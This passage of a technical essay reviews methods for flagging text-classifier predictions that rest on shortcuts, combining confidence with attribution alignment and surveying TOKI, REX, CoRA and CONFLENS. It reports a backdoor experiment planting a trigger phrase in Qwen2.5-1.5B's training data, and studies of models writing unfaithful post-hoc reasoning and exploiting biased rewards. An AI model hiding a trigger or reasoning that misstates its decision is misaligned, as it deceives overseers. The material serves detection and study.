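| Marked by anyone | 9 | 1.00 |
| Marked by at least two people | 6 | 0.67 |
| Marked by all three | 4 | 0.44 |

The same highlights can be a perfect match, an adequate match or a failure, depending on the merging rule. To interpret a cut-off, the team must first choose that rule and also know how well people do on the task. An IoU of 0.35 on HateXplain is as close to one annotator as another annotator typically gets, but on the Brazilian comments it would be well below the human level.

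The problem extends beyond hate speech. DeYoung and colleagues report an average human token F1 of 0.87 for checking factual claims and 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The second figure is probably too high, because the majority vote used to score each annotator includes that annotator's own choices. A classifier with a token F1 of 0.6 would be close to human agreement on the questions but far below it on the claims.

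The hospital could have two or three people mark a sample of notes and score each person against the others. Those scores would show what level of disagreement is normal, and the hospital could set a separate cut-off for each task or type of note. It can also test whether a note's poor match remains when a different person's marks are used.

Suppose the hospital adds the cardiologist's "58" and "aspirin" to the nurse's five words. The seven words cover 35% of the note and receive 20% of the header classifier's attribution, so the corrected score is (0.20 − 0.35) / 0.65 = −0.23. The score was −0.13 with the nurse's words alone. The match is worse than chance under both references because neither person marked the header.

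Suppose another classifier gives 60% of its attribution to "58" and "aspirin" and 10% to the nurse's words. Its corrected score is −0.20 against the nurse's list and 0.54 against the cardiologist's. The low score against the nurse's list reflects a medical disagreement between the nurse and the cardiologist, which the hospital has to settle before calling the classifier's rule a shortcut.

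## Combining the two scores into a flag

Each prediction now has a confidence score, c, and an alignment score, a. To choose which predictions to review, a team needs a rule for combining the scores, and cut-offs that produce no more flags than people have time to check.

### Four rules

The simplest rule uses **two thresholds**, flagging a prediction when confidence c is at or above one cut-off and alignment a is at or below another. The **gap** rule flags a prediction when c − a is large, and the **product** rule flags it when c(1 − a) is large. A **learned rejector** is a second, smaller classifier trained on predictions people have already judged. Training determines how much each score counts.

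The table shows the first three rules applied to five invented notes, with thresholds of 0.90 for confidence and 0.30 for alignment. Note A is the triage note with the "Rapid assessment form" header. Its alignment score is 0.15 because 15% of the attribution fell on the nurse's words.

| Note | c | a | Two thresholds | c − a | c(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.15 | Flag | 0.82 | 0.82 |
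| B | 0.91 | 0.29 | Flag | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.05 | No flag | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.46 | No flag | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.25 | No flag | 0.45 | 0.53 |

All three rules pick out note A. The two thresholds flag B but not C. The gap and the product rank C above B because C's very poor alignment makes up for its moderate confidence. If the hospital already sends notes below 0.90 to a nurse, flagging C wastes effort.

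The gap and the product disagree about D and E. The difference between them is

c(1 − a) − (c − a) = a(1 − c)

which is never more than 0.1 when c is at least 0.9. A team that examines only confident predictions can therefore use either one and get nearly the same ranking. In fact it will get nearly the ranking that alignment gives by itself, since c hardly varies in that range.

The two thresholds flag a note with c = 0.90 and a = 0.30 but pass one with c = 0.99 and a = 0.31, even though the second looks more suspicious. A reasonable compromise is to use the confidence threshold only to select notes, then rank them by alignment, lowest first. Reviewers work down the list until they run out of time.

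### Why subtraction needs a common scale

A confidence of 0.8 and an alignment of 0.8 don't mean the same thing. The first is a probability (if the classifier is well calibrated), and the second depends on which formula the team chose. For the triage note, the four alignment scores worked out earlier give four different gaps:

| Alignment score | a | c − a |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.125 | 0.845 |
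| Share of attribution | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| AUPRC | 0.355 | 0.615 |

With a cut-off of 0.80, the gap rule flags the note under the first two scores and passes it under the other two, even though the classifier, the note and the nurse's words are the same. The problem is more obvious after correcting for chance, because the corrected share of attribution was −0.13 and the gap becomes 1.10, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

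One fix is to replace each score with its percentile among reference predictions with the same label. Suppose the note's confidence is higher than that of 80% of the reference notes and its alignment is higher than that of 3%. The gap is then 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77. Intersection over union and token F1 now give the same gap, because they rank individual texts in the same order. With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the confidence percentile either.

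Percentiles only identify unusual predictions, so they can miss a widespread shortcut. If most of the reference notes marked "immediate" carry the header and the classifier relies on it, poor alignment is normal among them and the triage note gets a percentile near the middle. The team should check the average corrected alignment for each label before converting scores to percentiles. The two-threshold rule avoids the scale problem because it never subtracts one score from the other, but its alignment threshold still applies to only one alignment formula.

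### How many flags are right

Most confident predictions probably don't rely on a shortcut, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 confident predictions, of which 500 rely on a shortcut and 9,500 don't. If the check catches 70% of the 500, it correctly flags 350.

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | All flags | Share that are right |
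|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 350 | 950 | 1,300 | 27% |
| 2% | 350 | 190 | 540 | 65% |

In general, if π is the share of predictions that use a shortcut, t the share of those that the check catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When 27% of flags are correct, reviewers spend nearly three-quarters of their time on false alarms. That is still over five times better than reading confident predictions at random, of which 5% use a shortcut. The better check, with a 2% false-alarm rate, loses its advantage if shortcuts are rarer. With 100 shortcut predictions instead of 500, 70 of its 268 flags are correct, or 26%.

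A team can't get from the first row to the second just by tightening the alignment threshold, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more shortcuts. If it cut the false alarm rate to 2% and the catch rate to 40%, 200 of the 390 flags would be correct, or 51%. To reduce false alarms while keeping the catch rate at 70%, the team needs a better attribution method or better reference evidence.

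Both rows also leave 150 shortcut predictions unflagged, and a review of the flags alone can't reveal them.

### Setting thresholds for a fixed number of reviews

The rates t and f are unknown for real shortcuts, but a team can estimate them by planting shortcuts of its own. The team needs a copy of the classifier that has learned a planted cue, and held-out texts with and without that cue.

1. **Fix the confidence threshold first, after any recalibration.** The natural value is the point above which nobody reviews the prediction.

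2. **Confirm the planted cases.** A text counts as a planted shortcut only if the copy's answer changes when the team removes the cue. Otherwise the classifier may have had enough other evidence, and a missing flag would not be a mistake.

3. **Measure each label separately.** For several alignment thresholds, the team records how many planted cases the check catches and how many clean texts it flags.

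4. **Count the flags on recent real texts.** This needs no labels, so the team can see directly whether a threshold produces more flags than people can review.

5. **Choose the combination that catches most within the limit.** The thresholds can differ between labels.

6. **Test the choice on new data.** The team should use texts that played no part in choosing the thresholds, and a kind of planted cue that it didn't use for tuning.

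Suppose the hospital uses its three-label classifier and staff can review 800 notes a month. The classifier makes 4,000 confident "immediate" predictions and 6,000 confident "urgent" ones, and 5% of each use a shortcut. The hospital leaves out "non-urgent" because that label may have no evidence words to match. These figures are invented.

| Label | Flag if alignment is at most | Planted cases caught | Clean notes flagged | Expected true flags | Expected flags |
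|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.05 | 40% | 0.5% | 80 | 99 |
| Immediate | 0.10 | 60% | 1% | 120 | 158 |
| Immediate | 0.20 | 85% | 4% | 170 | 322 |
| Urgent | 0.05 | 60% | 5% | 180 | 465 |
| Urgent | 0.10 | 70% | 8% | 210 | 666 |
| Urgent | 0.20 | 80% | 20% | 240 | 1,380 |

A shared threshold of 0.10 would produce 824 flags, which is too many, and 330 of them would be correct. With thresholds of 0.20 for "immediate" and 0.05 for "urgent", the hospital gets 787 flags, of which 350 are correct. Separate thresholds help here because the evidence for "urgent" is vaguer, so even a sound classifier often matches it poorly.

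The calculation gives a missed shortcut the same weight under both labels. If a wrong "urgent" does more harm than a wrong "immediate", the hospital should give "urgent" more weight.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways of setting a similar threshold for rejecting predictions with poor explanations. One matches the number of rejections to what users can handle, as in the example. The other sets the rejection rate to the share of poor explanations in the training data. The second makes sense only if that share will stay the same, which a team worried about shortcuts has reason to doubt.

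The estimates from planted cues have two biases. A planted cue usually predicts the label perfectly and dominates the attribution, so t is probably too high for subtler cues. The false-alarm rate may also be too high, because "clean" means only that the text lacks the planted cue. If the classifier has also learned to use the hospital's real header, the check will correctly flag clean notes that contain it, but the team will count those flags as errors. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the apparent false alarms, which may reveal a real shortcut.

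### Grouping flags by the word responsible

A shortcut is a rule that the classifier applies repeatedly, whereas a single odd attribution may be noise. KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random sampling, so they sometimes give an unimportant word a high score by accident. There is little to investigate if "since" tops the attribution in one flagged note, but a word like "Rapid" that does so in 120 notes is a possible shortcut.

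To group the flags, the team finds the highest-scored word in each flagged text that isn't in the reference evidence, then counts flags by word and label. It also needs to count how many confidently classified texts contain the word, because common words appear in many flags by chance.

| Word | Confident "immediate" notes containing it | Flags where it scored highest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 130 | 120 | 92% |
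| since | 2,600 | 25 | 1% |
| aspirin | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The number of flags needed to suspect a word depends on how many words the team examines. If a word occurs in 50 confident predictions, false alarms strike 2% of texts at random, and every false alarm on these texts names this word, the team would expect one flag. The word would get five or more flags about 0.3% of the time, so among 5,000 such words, about 16 would reach five by chance. Ten flags would be convincing, since each word has about a one in 20 million chance of reaching ten.

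The random model makes the check look more reliable than it is, because attribution errors aren't always random. A badly chosen baseline can give the same word too much credit in every text. Gaps in the reference evidence also recur across texts. "Aspirin" may be in the table only because the nurse didn't mark it, while the cardiologist would have. A large group therefore rules out random noise, but the team still has to decide whether the cause is a shortcut, a gap in the reference evidence or a systematic fault in the attribution.

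Grouping also saves time. If 350 true flags come from three cues, reviewers can read ten notes from each group and judge each cue once, instead of judging all 350 notes separately. Words that nearly always occur together, such as "Rapid", "assessment" and "form", belong in one group, because their shares of the attribution may vary from note to note. Reviewers leave flags that fit no group until last, but a rare shortcut could be among them.

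### TOKI

The most developed automatic check of this kind for text is TOKI, by Nguyen Tung and colleagues. It judges whether a correct prediction relied mainly on words related in meaning to its label, and it does so without human rationales. It first builds a list of keywords for each label:

1. It runs an attribution method on training texts that the classifier labelled correctly, and collects the most influential words.
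2. It averages each word's score over all the explanations in which the word appears.
3. It groups the words by the similarity of their embeddings.
4. It keeps the groups whose average embedding is close enough to that of the label's name. The words in these groups are the keywords, and the rest are non-keywords.

Grouping lets TOKI accept a word as a keyword even if it is only indirectly related to the label, as long as its group contains words that are close to the label's name.

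To decide what counts as close enough, Nguyen Tung and colleagues took about 32,000 pairs of synonyms from a dictionary and 32,000 random pairs of words, then searched for the similarity threshold that best separated the two sets. They set the cut-off for forming groups by hand, at 0.3. Above 0.6, TOKI accepted every word as a keyword and so trusted every prediction.

For a new prediction, TOKI looks up the nearest listed word for each influential word. If that neighbour is a keyword, the influential word counts as related to the label. TOKI then compares two totals:

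trustworthy if: total score of related words ≥ total score of unrelated words

The method determines the result by a vote across six kinds of embedding. In effect, it is an alignment score with a fixed threshold of 50% of the attribution on related words, and it does not use confidence.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on 5,854 correct predictions, each labeled "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy", from ten classifiers. Their baseline classed any prediction with confidence below 0.9 as untrustworthy. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with LIME as the attribution method.

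| Source of predictions | Untrustworthy | Caught by TOKI | TOKI's false alarms | Caught by low confidence | False alarms from low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier crowdworker study | 47 of 358 | 30 | 8 | 16 | 51 |
| CAMS, posts about mental health | 739 of 1,945 | 573 | 71 | 541 | 551 |
| HateXplain | 304 of 3,306 | 201 | 117 | 184 | 1,066 |
| New annotations, six datasets | 19 of 245 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 17 |

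Over all four sources, about 80% of TOKI's flags were correct, compared with 31% of flags based on low confidence. The share of correct flags varies with the base rate, as in the calculation above. On the new annotations, where only 8% of the predictions were untrustworthy, half of TOKI's flags were wrong.

The paper's abstract claims "142% higher accuracy" than the confidence baseline, which most likely means that TOKI's accuracy was about 1.4 times the baseline's. TOKI was right on about 91% of the predictions and the baseline on about 65%, so TOKI's accuracy was 141% of the baseline's. A figure 142% higher than the baseline's would be 157%, which is impossible. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a rule that trusted every prediction would have been right 81% of the time, well ahead of the baseline, and would have matched TOKI's 92% on the 245 new annotations.

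The baseline treats low confidence as a sign that a prediction is untrustworthy, while the two-signal check looks for poor alignment where confidence is high. The comparison therefore shows that low confidence can't replace an alignment score, but not whether adding a high-confidence condition would improve TOKI. A more useful finding for the check is that 6–24% of predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were untrustworthy, depending on the source.

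For CAMS and HateXplain, which supply 90% of the predictions, a prediction counted as trustworthy if at least half of its most influential words were in the human rationale. These labels are therefore alignment scores with a threshold, not direct human judgments. TOKI's success on them means that it can predict agreement with human rationales without having any, which would save a team a lot of annotation, but it does not show whether the classifiers used shortcuts.

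These labels also depend on the attribution method. Accuracy is an average of the success rates on trustworthy and untrustworthy predictions, weighted by how common each is, so the share of each label can be calculated from the published figures. On HateXplain, the figures imply that 91% of predictions were labeled trustworthy with LIME, 87% with word deletion, and only 25% with gradients. Nguyen Tung and colleagues seem to have recomputed the labels for each method, although the classifier and its predictions were the same. A team that used gradients would have concluded that three-quarters of the classifier's correct answers were suspect.

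For the 245 new annotations, three trained people judged whether LIME's scores made sense. TOKI also used LIME's scores, so if LIME scored the wrong words highly, the error affected both the annotations and TOKI's results.

TOKI depends heavily on its keyword groups. When Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared influential words directly with the label's name, accuracy on HateXplain fell from 93% to 10%, because this version labeled nearly every prediction untrustworthy. TOKI is also slow with LIME, which makes 5,000 altered copies of each text. Each HateXplain prediction took about 140 seconds on a laptop, so 10,000 predictions would take about 16 days. Deletion took only 1.5 seconds per prediction.

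Nguyen Tung and colleagues also used TOKI's word lists to attack the classifiers by replacing a keyword with a similar word that the classifier associates less strongly with the label, such as "humorous" for "entertaining". On Amazon reviews, this changed the predicted label of 36% of texts, compared with 19% for an established attack. This suggests that the lists partly reflect what the classifiers use. But they tested the attack on random samples of texts and didn't compare flagged predictions with unflagged ones, so the results don't show that flagged predictions are easier to change.

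### Learning when to reject an explanation

TOKI uses a threshold fixed in advance. Stradiotti and colleagues instead train a rejector, REX, to detect poor explanations. If REX's score is too low, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person.

REX takes as input the attribution scores and two measurements of them, faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness depends on how much the prediction changes when the system alters the important or the unimportant inputs. Stability is the average correlation between ten explanations of the same prediction. The rejector learns from examples that people have rated, and users can also mark individual inputs whose scores look wrong.

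In the main test with people, a model used five measurements, such as the distance to the goal and the position of the goalkeeper, to estimate the probability that a football shot would result in a goal. Stradiotti and colleagues recruited 175 people who watched and played football, and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. They dropped inattentive participants and explanations on which people disagreed strongly, which left 718 explanations. They then used the AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance, to measure how well each strategy ranked good explanations above poor ones.

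| Strategy | AUROC |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| Adapted version of an earlier score trained on human ratings | 0.53 |
| Reject unusual explanations | 0.49 |
| Reject low-confidence predictions | 0.46 |
| Reject unusual inputs | 0.39 |

The two standard strategies, rejecting unconfident predictions and rejecting unusual inputs, were no better than chance. REX was significantly better than all its competitors, but its score of 0.64 is still modest, since it would rank a good explanation above a poor one about two times in three.

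The confidence result needs some care. About 10% of shots result in a goal, so the model predicts "no goal" with high confidence for most shots, and its confidence can do little to distinguish one explanation from another. A triage classifier with a more even mix of labels might behave differently.

Stradiotti and colleagues also tested REX on five tabular datasets with simulated judgements of the explanations, and its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. An explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, which gave REX an advantage because its inputs included the faithfulness and stability measurements.

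In one of these tests, on sleep-stage data, rejecting low-confidence predictions had an AUROC of 0.24, far below chance. More confident predictions tended to have worse explanations, which is the pattern the two-signal check looks for. On synthetic breast cancer data, the AUROC was 0.62, so more confident predictions tended to have somewhat better explanations. It isn't safe to assume either direction, but a learned rejector could detect which one applies.

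Giving REX the model's prediction as an extra input did not improve REX's results. But the paper defines a prediction as the chosen label, so this doesn't show whether the confidence score would have helped.

REX would need changes to work on text. Its rejector can learn that distance to the goal ought to matter because a table has the same columns in every row, but notes contain different words each time. A text version would more sensibly take c, a, faithfulness, stability and the predicted label as inputs. These would not need a common scale, since training sets the weights. The team would also have to train the rejector on cases where an experiment has confirmed or ruled out a shortcut. If it learns only from ratings of how sensible an explanation looks, it will accept a shortcut whenever the explanation looks plausible.

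### Certifying predictions and certifying explanations

All these rules assume that attribution adds something that tests of predictions can't. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a version of this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They consider any measure that depends only on the test inputs, their correct labels and the model's outputs. Such measures include accuracy, confidence, calibration and conformal coverage, which is how often a set of labels proposed by the model contains the correct one.

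The proof builds two models. Let s(x) be the score that a sound model gives to input x, and let v(x) be a feature that is zero for every input in the test data. The compromised model's score is

s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

where W is a large weight. On the test data, v(x) is zero and the two models give identical answers, so no measure of those answers can tell them apart. Once inputs with v(x) = 1 arrive, the compromised model's answers can change. In a synthetic check with W = 8, both models looked the same on test data, but the compromised one's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 after the feature appeared.

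For text, v could be a word that appears in none of the test notes. Shakhovska and colleagues present the argument as a proof that such pairs exist and do not claim that ordinary classifiers contain such a feature. They also show that the result holds approximately when the feature is rare in the test data instead of absent.

They draw a stronger practical conclusion, that someone without access to a model's weights or internal calculations can't certify it against this kind of failure before use. That follows under the theorem's conditions, but they leave out the obvious option of testing the classifier on texts chosen for the purpose. Without access to the weights, a team could add a suspect word to existing notes and see whether the output changes, though it would have to guess the word.

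Shakhovska and colleagues then tested the idea on 30,066 messages from Telegram channels that report on war. A simple linear classifier predicted from a message's text whether it would be forwarded a lot or a little. The researchers planted a rare cue in a growing share of the training messages that were forwarded a lot, and later added it to arbitrary messages.

| Measure | No training messages poisoned | 80% of much-forwarded messages poisoned |
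|---|---|---|
| Messages misread as much-forwarded when the cue is added | 28% | 88% |
| Accuracy on matching validation data | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Conformal coverage (target 0.90) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Change in attribution profile | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Accuracy improved as the model came to rely on the shortcut, and coverage did not reveal the problem. The last row shows how much the model's overall pattern of word scores differs from a reference pattern, where 0 means no change. This difference rose with the attack's success (correlation 0.79).

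Shakhovska and colleagues allow a change of up to 0.20 before they withhold the explanation certificate, so the almost fully captured model, with a change of 0.18, would still have passed. The measure averages over thousands of features, so one powerful cue moves it only a little. The individual features were more revealing, since half of the twenty largest increases in attribution belonged to the planted cue. This supports grouping flags by word instead of relying on one overall score.

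A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model adapted to the same task. With the trigger phrase in 20% of one class's training messages, the model classified 99% of little-forwarded messages as much-forwarded when the trigger was added to them, up from 39% with no poisoning. Coverage on clean data stayed at 0.88–0.90. The attributions also failed to reveal the trigger, because the researchers computed them on clean messages, which didn't contain it. The poisoning results come from one run per setting.

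The same applies to the two-signal check, because it scores only the words in the text it is given. A clean result on last year's notes doesn't show that the classifier will ignore a form title that first appears next month. The hospital would have to keep running the check on new notes, because the title can receive attribution only in notes that contain it. Shakhovska and colleagues didn't test the check on messages that contained the trigger.

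### The missing test of the combined rule

No published experiment appears to compare the combined rule with confidence alone and with alignment alone on text that contains known shortcuts. TOKI's evaluation uses text but never combines the signals, and its labels mostly measure agreement with rationales. REX's tests used tabular data.

Shakhovska and colleagues compared the signals separately and together. On Reddit posts about the climate, a measure of prediction quality explained 57% of the variation in a model's error rate, and adding the attribution measure raised this to 67%. This suggests that the two signals carry different information about when a model makes more errors. But each data point was a model under particular conditions, such as a given year and amount of training data, so the result can't show which individual predictions rest on a shortcut.

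A team could test this directly by planting cues in a text dataset, confirming which predictions depend on them, and ranking the predictions by c, by low a, by c − a and by c(1 − a). It would then count the shortcut predictions among the first 500 in each ranking. The ranking by low a should include predictions at every level of confidence, because it would hardly differ from the combined rankings if it included only confident ones.

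The test's result could depend on the choice of cue. A cue that predicts the label perfectly tends to make the classifier confident whenever it appears, so nearly all the shortcut predictions would have high confidence and the combined rule would look good. The test should include cues that agree with the label only 70% or 80% of the time, as real cues often do, because a classifier may follow them with a confidence of 0.75. Until somebody runs such a test, the best reason for the confidence threshold is that nobody else reviews confident predictions.

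## Classifiers that write out their reasons

A large language model can label a triage note and explain the label in sentences. Suppose one marks the invented note "immediate" and writes, "He is pale and clammy with a blood pressure of 80/50, so he may be in shock." A team can compare this explanation with the nurse's five words without an attribution method, and the two match very well. If the header "Rapid assessment form" produced the label, however, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and a check based only on the explanation will pass the note.

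### Whether the text describes the process

A model's explanation can influence the label only if the model writes it before the label. In this format, known as chain of thought, each new word becomes part of the input for the next. Even then, the explanation may not describe how the model reached the label.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The notes let the person continue the work, but they can leave out most of the calculation and may be in a private code. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models left decisive factors out of their written reasoning, and others in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly. They conclude that the text is not a faithful explanation, but the experiments support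 only the weaker claim that we can't assume it is.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. The triage explanation suggests that the label would stay the same if the hospital removed the header, and that it would change if the man looked well and had normal blood pressure. The hospital can test both predictions, though the results won't reveal the model's computation. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers text classification, also treats a fully faithful explanation as unavailable and trains models on approximations, such as naming a word that influenced the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that such proxies rest on different assumptions and may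 capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Shortcut tests from 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested how well eight language models, including GPT-4, judge whether one sentence implies another. Their test sets targeted six shortcuts: shared words, shared word sequences, shared clauses, negation, the position of information, and writing style. For negation, they added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, which don't change the correct label. When GPT-4 gave only a label, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% with these additions.

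Asking for step-by-step reasoning often improved accuracy, but not always. On pairs where a shared clause wrongly suggests that the first sentence implies the second, LLaMA2-Chat-13B rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 40.2% to 35.3%. The models' stated confidence was rarely below 60%, and it exceeded their accuracy by more on the shortcut sets than on ordinary sentences.

Yuan and colleagues report that, for most models, more than half of the explanations contained contradictions. Their automatic measure probably overstates the problem, because it failed an explanation if any two steps had an estimated probability of contradiction above one in three. On one set of sentence pairs that shared words, GPT-4 got every label right, yet only 11.3% of its explanations passed. An explanation of why "the actor encouraged the lawyer" doesn't follow from "the actor was encouraged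 by the lawyer" has to mention both statements, and the measure may well have counted that as a contradiction.

The closest result for ordinary text classification comes from a smaller test on SST-2 film reviews, where the added negations lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 8.0 points. The models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a shortcut can do far more damage in one task than in another.

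### Explanations that cite words against the label

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, studied text classification directly. DeepSeek-R1 labelled and explained 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news articles and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology). Patil then trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. For each text, the classifier gave every word a contribution:

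contribution = weight of the word in the text × the classifier's coefficient for the class

Positive contributions support the class and negative ones count against it. Patil took up to five of the strongest words or word pairs of each kind and measured what share of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the results with logistic regression as the linear classifier:

| Dataset | Supporting words mentioned: right answers, wrong answers | Opposing words mentioned: right answers, wrong answers |
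|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5%, 30.2% | 12.0%, 21.1% |
| AG News | 53.4%, 47.2% | 15.4%, 24.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 27.7%, 21.2% | 13.0%, 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong answers mentioned fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. The meaning of this result depends on which class the words support or oppose, and Patil describes that class in two ways. Some passages refer to the predicted label, but the detailed method uses the class that the linear classifier predicted. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly files a sports story under business and the linear classifier correctly predicts sport. Under the detailed method, "sponsor" counts as an opposing word because it points away from sport, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. An explanation that defends a wrong label well will therefore tend to mention opposing words.

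Patil also removed words from the news articles. Accuracy was 84.7% on the complete articles, 84.75% without the supporting words, 85.37% without random words and 87.68% without the opposing words. The opposing words seem to have led DeepSeek-R1 to some wrong answers. The evidence that it needed the supporting words is weaker, because removing them barely changed its accuracy. Other clues in the articles may have made up for their absence.

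In the two-signal check, the linear classifier would have the same weakness as any statistic of the training data. It would learn that "Rapid" supports "immediate", so an explanation that openly cited the form would score well. The study also has no confidence score, and on IMDB the averages for right and wrong answers are so close that a flag for a single review may not be useful.

### How CoRA scores a rationale

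*CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence with the quality of a written rationale, meaning the model's own reasoning rather than words marked by a person. The model answers a multiple-choice question by writing a few numbered steps and then a letter. Its confidence, C, is the probability of that letter after those steps, divided by the total probability of all the option letters.

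A second language model, the judge, reads the question, the options, the rationale and the chosen answer. It may also get background facts, but not the correct answer. It rates how well the rationale supports the chosen answer, and the ratings produce a score between 0 and 1:

Q = 0.75 × general score + 0.25 × task score − penalty for severe flaws

The general score gives 30% of its weight to the use of evidence, 25% to the link between reasoning and answer, 20% each to task understanding and coherence, and 5% to structure. An answer the program can't read gets a Q of 0. The task score averages two ratings, which for medicine are factual correctness and clinical application. The mismatch for one answer is |C − Q|, and Xiong and colleagues average it over all answers.

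In their example, a model correctly answers "swallow" to a science question with near-perfect confidence, but its rationale claims that bats lay eggs. Suppose the judge gives the rationale half marks for evidence, none for factual correctness and full marks for everything else. The general score is then 0.85 and the task score 0.5, so Q is 0.76. If C is 0.99, the mismatch is 0.23.

The mismatch is an absolute difference, so it also counts low confidence in a well-supported answer. The two-signal check flags only confidence that exceeds the evidence. The subtraction has the same scale problem as the gap rule, because C is a probability and Q depends on a judge's marking.

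### Training against the mismatch

CoRA uses these scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce answers that earn higher rewards. It first calculates a combined score, kept between 0 and 1:

T = 0.6Q + 0.4C − 0.6 × max(C − Q, 0) − 0.4 × max(Q − C, 0)

The reward is then

right answer: 1 + 0.2T − 0.1 × max(C − Q, 0)

wrong answer: −0.2C − 0.1 × max(C − Q, 0)

The swallow answer scores about 1.12. It would score 1.20 if Q rose to 0.99, and −0.22 if the answer were wrong. Correctness therefore matters most when some attempts are right and others wrong. But the training method compares eight attempts at the same question, so if all eight are right, the quality of the rationale and the confidence determine which ones it reinforces.

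Xiong and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 questions per dataset and tested them on 500. On the mathematics questions (MathQA), CoRA had the lowest average mismatch for every model and judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, CoRA reduced mismatch by an average of 26.5% across the three models compared with training that rewarded only correctness. This appears to be the source of the paper's headline figure. Accuracy hardly changed.

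The medical questions (MedQA) gave a less consistent result. Each cell shows the mismatch after correctness-only training, then after CoRA.

| Judge | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.058, 0.051 | 0.223, 0.203 | 0.169, 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.163, 0.169 | 0.286, 0.323 | 0.268, 0.204 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.094, 0.101 | 0.241, 0.260 | 0.246, 0.157 |

CoRA does better for all three models when Llama is the judge, but worse for two of them with each of the other judges. Those judges include GPT-OSS, even though it was also the judge during CoRA's training.

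Gemma's large improvement shows a risk of using the mismatch as a flag. After CoRA training, Gemma answered 55.6% of the medical questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.422, which implies an average confidence of about 0.98 if it was overconfident throughout. Llama, the judge, gave Gemma's rationales an average Q of 0.94. The mismatch nearly disappeared because Llama rated the rationales higher after training, so a check based on C − Q would miss most of Gemma's wrong answers.

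The calculation also shows that confidence contributed little. When C is almost always close to 1, |C − Q| nearly equals 1 − Q. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes the same saturation in reasoning models generally. It occurs because the uncertainty is spread over the reasoning, leaving little at the answer. For example, if a rationale ends with "so the answer must be B", a high probability for "B" is expected.

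### What a judge can and can't detect

The three judges gave Gemma's CoRA rationales on MedQA average scores of 0.94, 0.84 and 0.79. A team using a cut-off of 0.80 could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same text by switching judges. Xiong and colleagues did not compare the judges with people, and they say that judge scores shouldn't replace human assessment.

Using several judges can reveal that kind of disagreement, but it doesn't help when the rationale leaves out the shortcut. All three judges could give full marks to the explanation about shock, because each sees only a sensible argument from real symptoms. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale can satisfy the rubric without reflecting the model's decision process.

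A team could use CoRA's scores on a text classifier by calculating C over its own labels with the same formula, but it would have to replace the task ratings. For triage, it would want a rating of whether the rationale's facts appear in the note. All the published results come from multiple-choice questions, where a useful rationale often has to include some inference. The rationale for a sentiment label may need only "the reviewer calls the film dull", which gives a judge less to assess.

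### Confidence during the reasoning

CoRA measures a model's confidence after it has finished reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CONFLENS, which measures confidence after every step by cutting off the reasoning, making the model answer immediately and recording its confidence. CONFLENS then calculates the area under the confidence curve, which is roughly the average confidence over the course of the reasoning.

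| Invented example | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gradual increase | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Both answers end with a confidence of 0.98, so the final confidence can't distinguish them. In the first, the model was nearly certain before it had written anything, so the later steps could add little to its confidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens when a model takes its answer from a shortcut and then writes reasoning to justify it.

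They tested the idea on mathematics and code, with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, in three settings:

- **Explicit hint.** The question begins with a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is correct.
- **Implicit hint.** The correct answer appears without comment, for example as the question's index number, and training teaches the model to use it.
- **Reward bias.** The program that grades answers during training also accepts wrong ones with a certain feature. In mathematics, it accepts any number divisible by 5.

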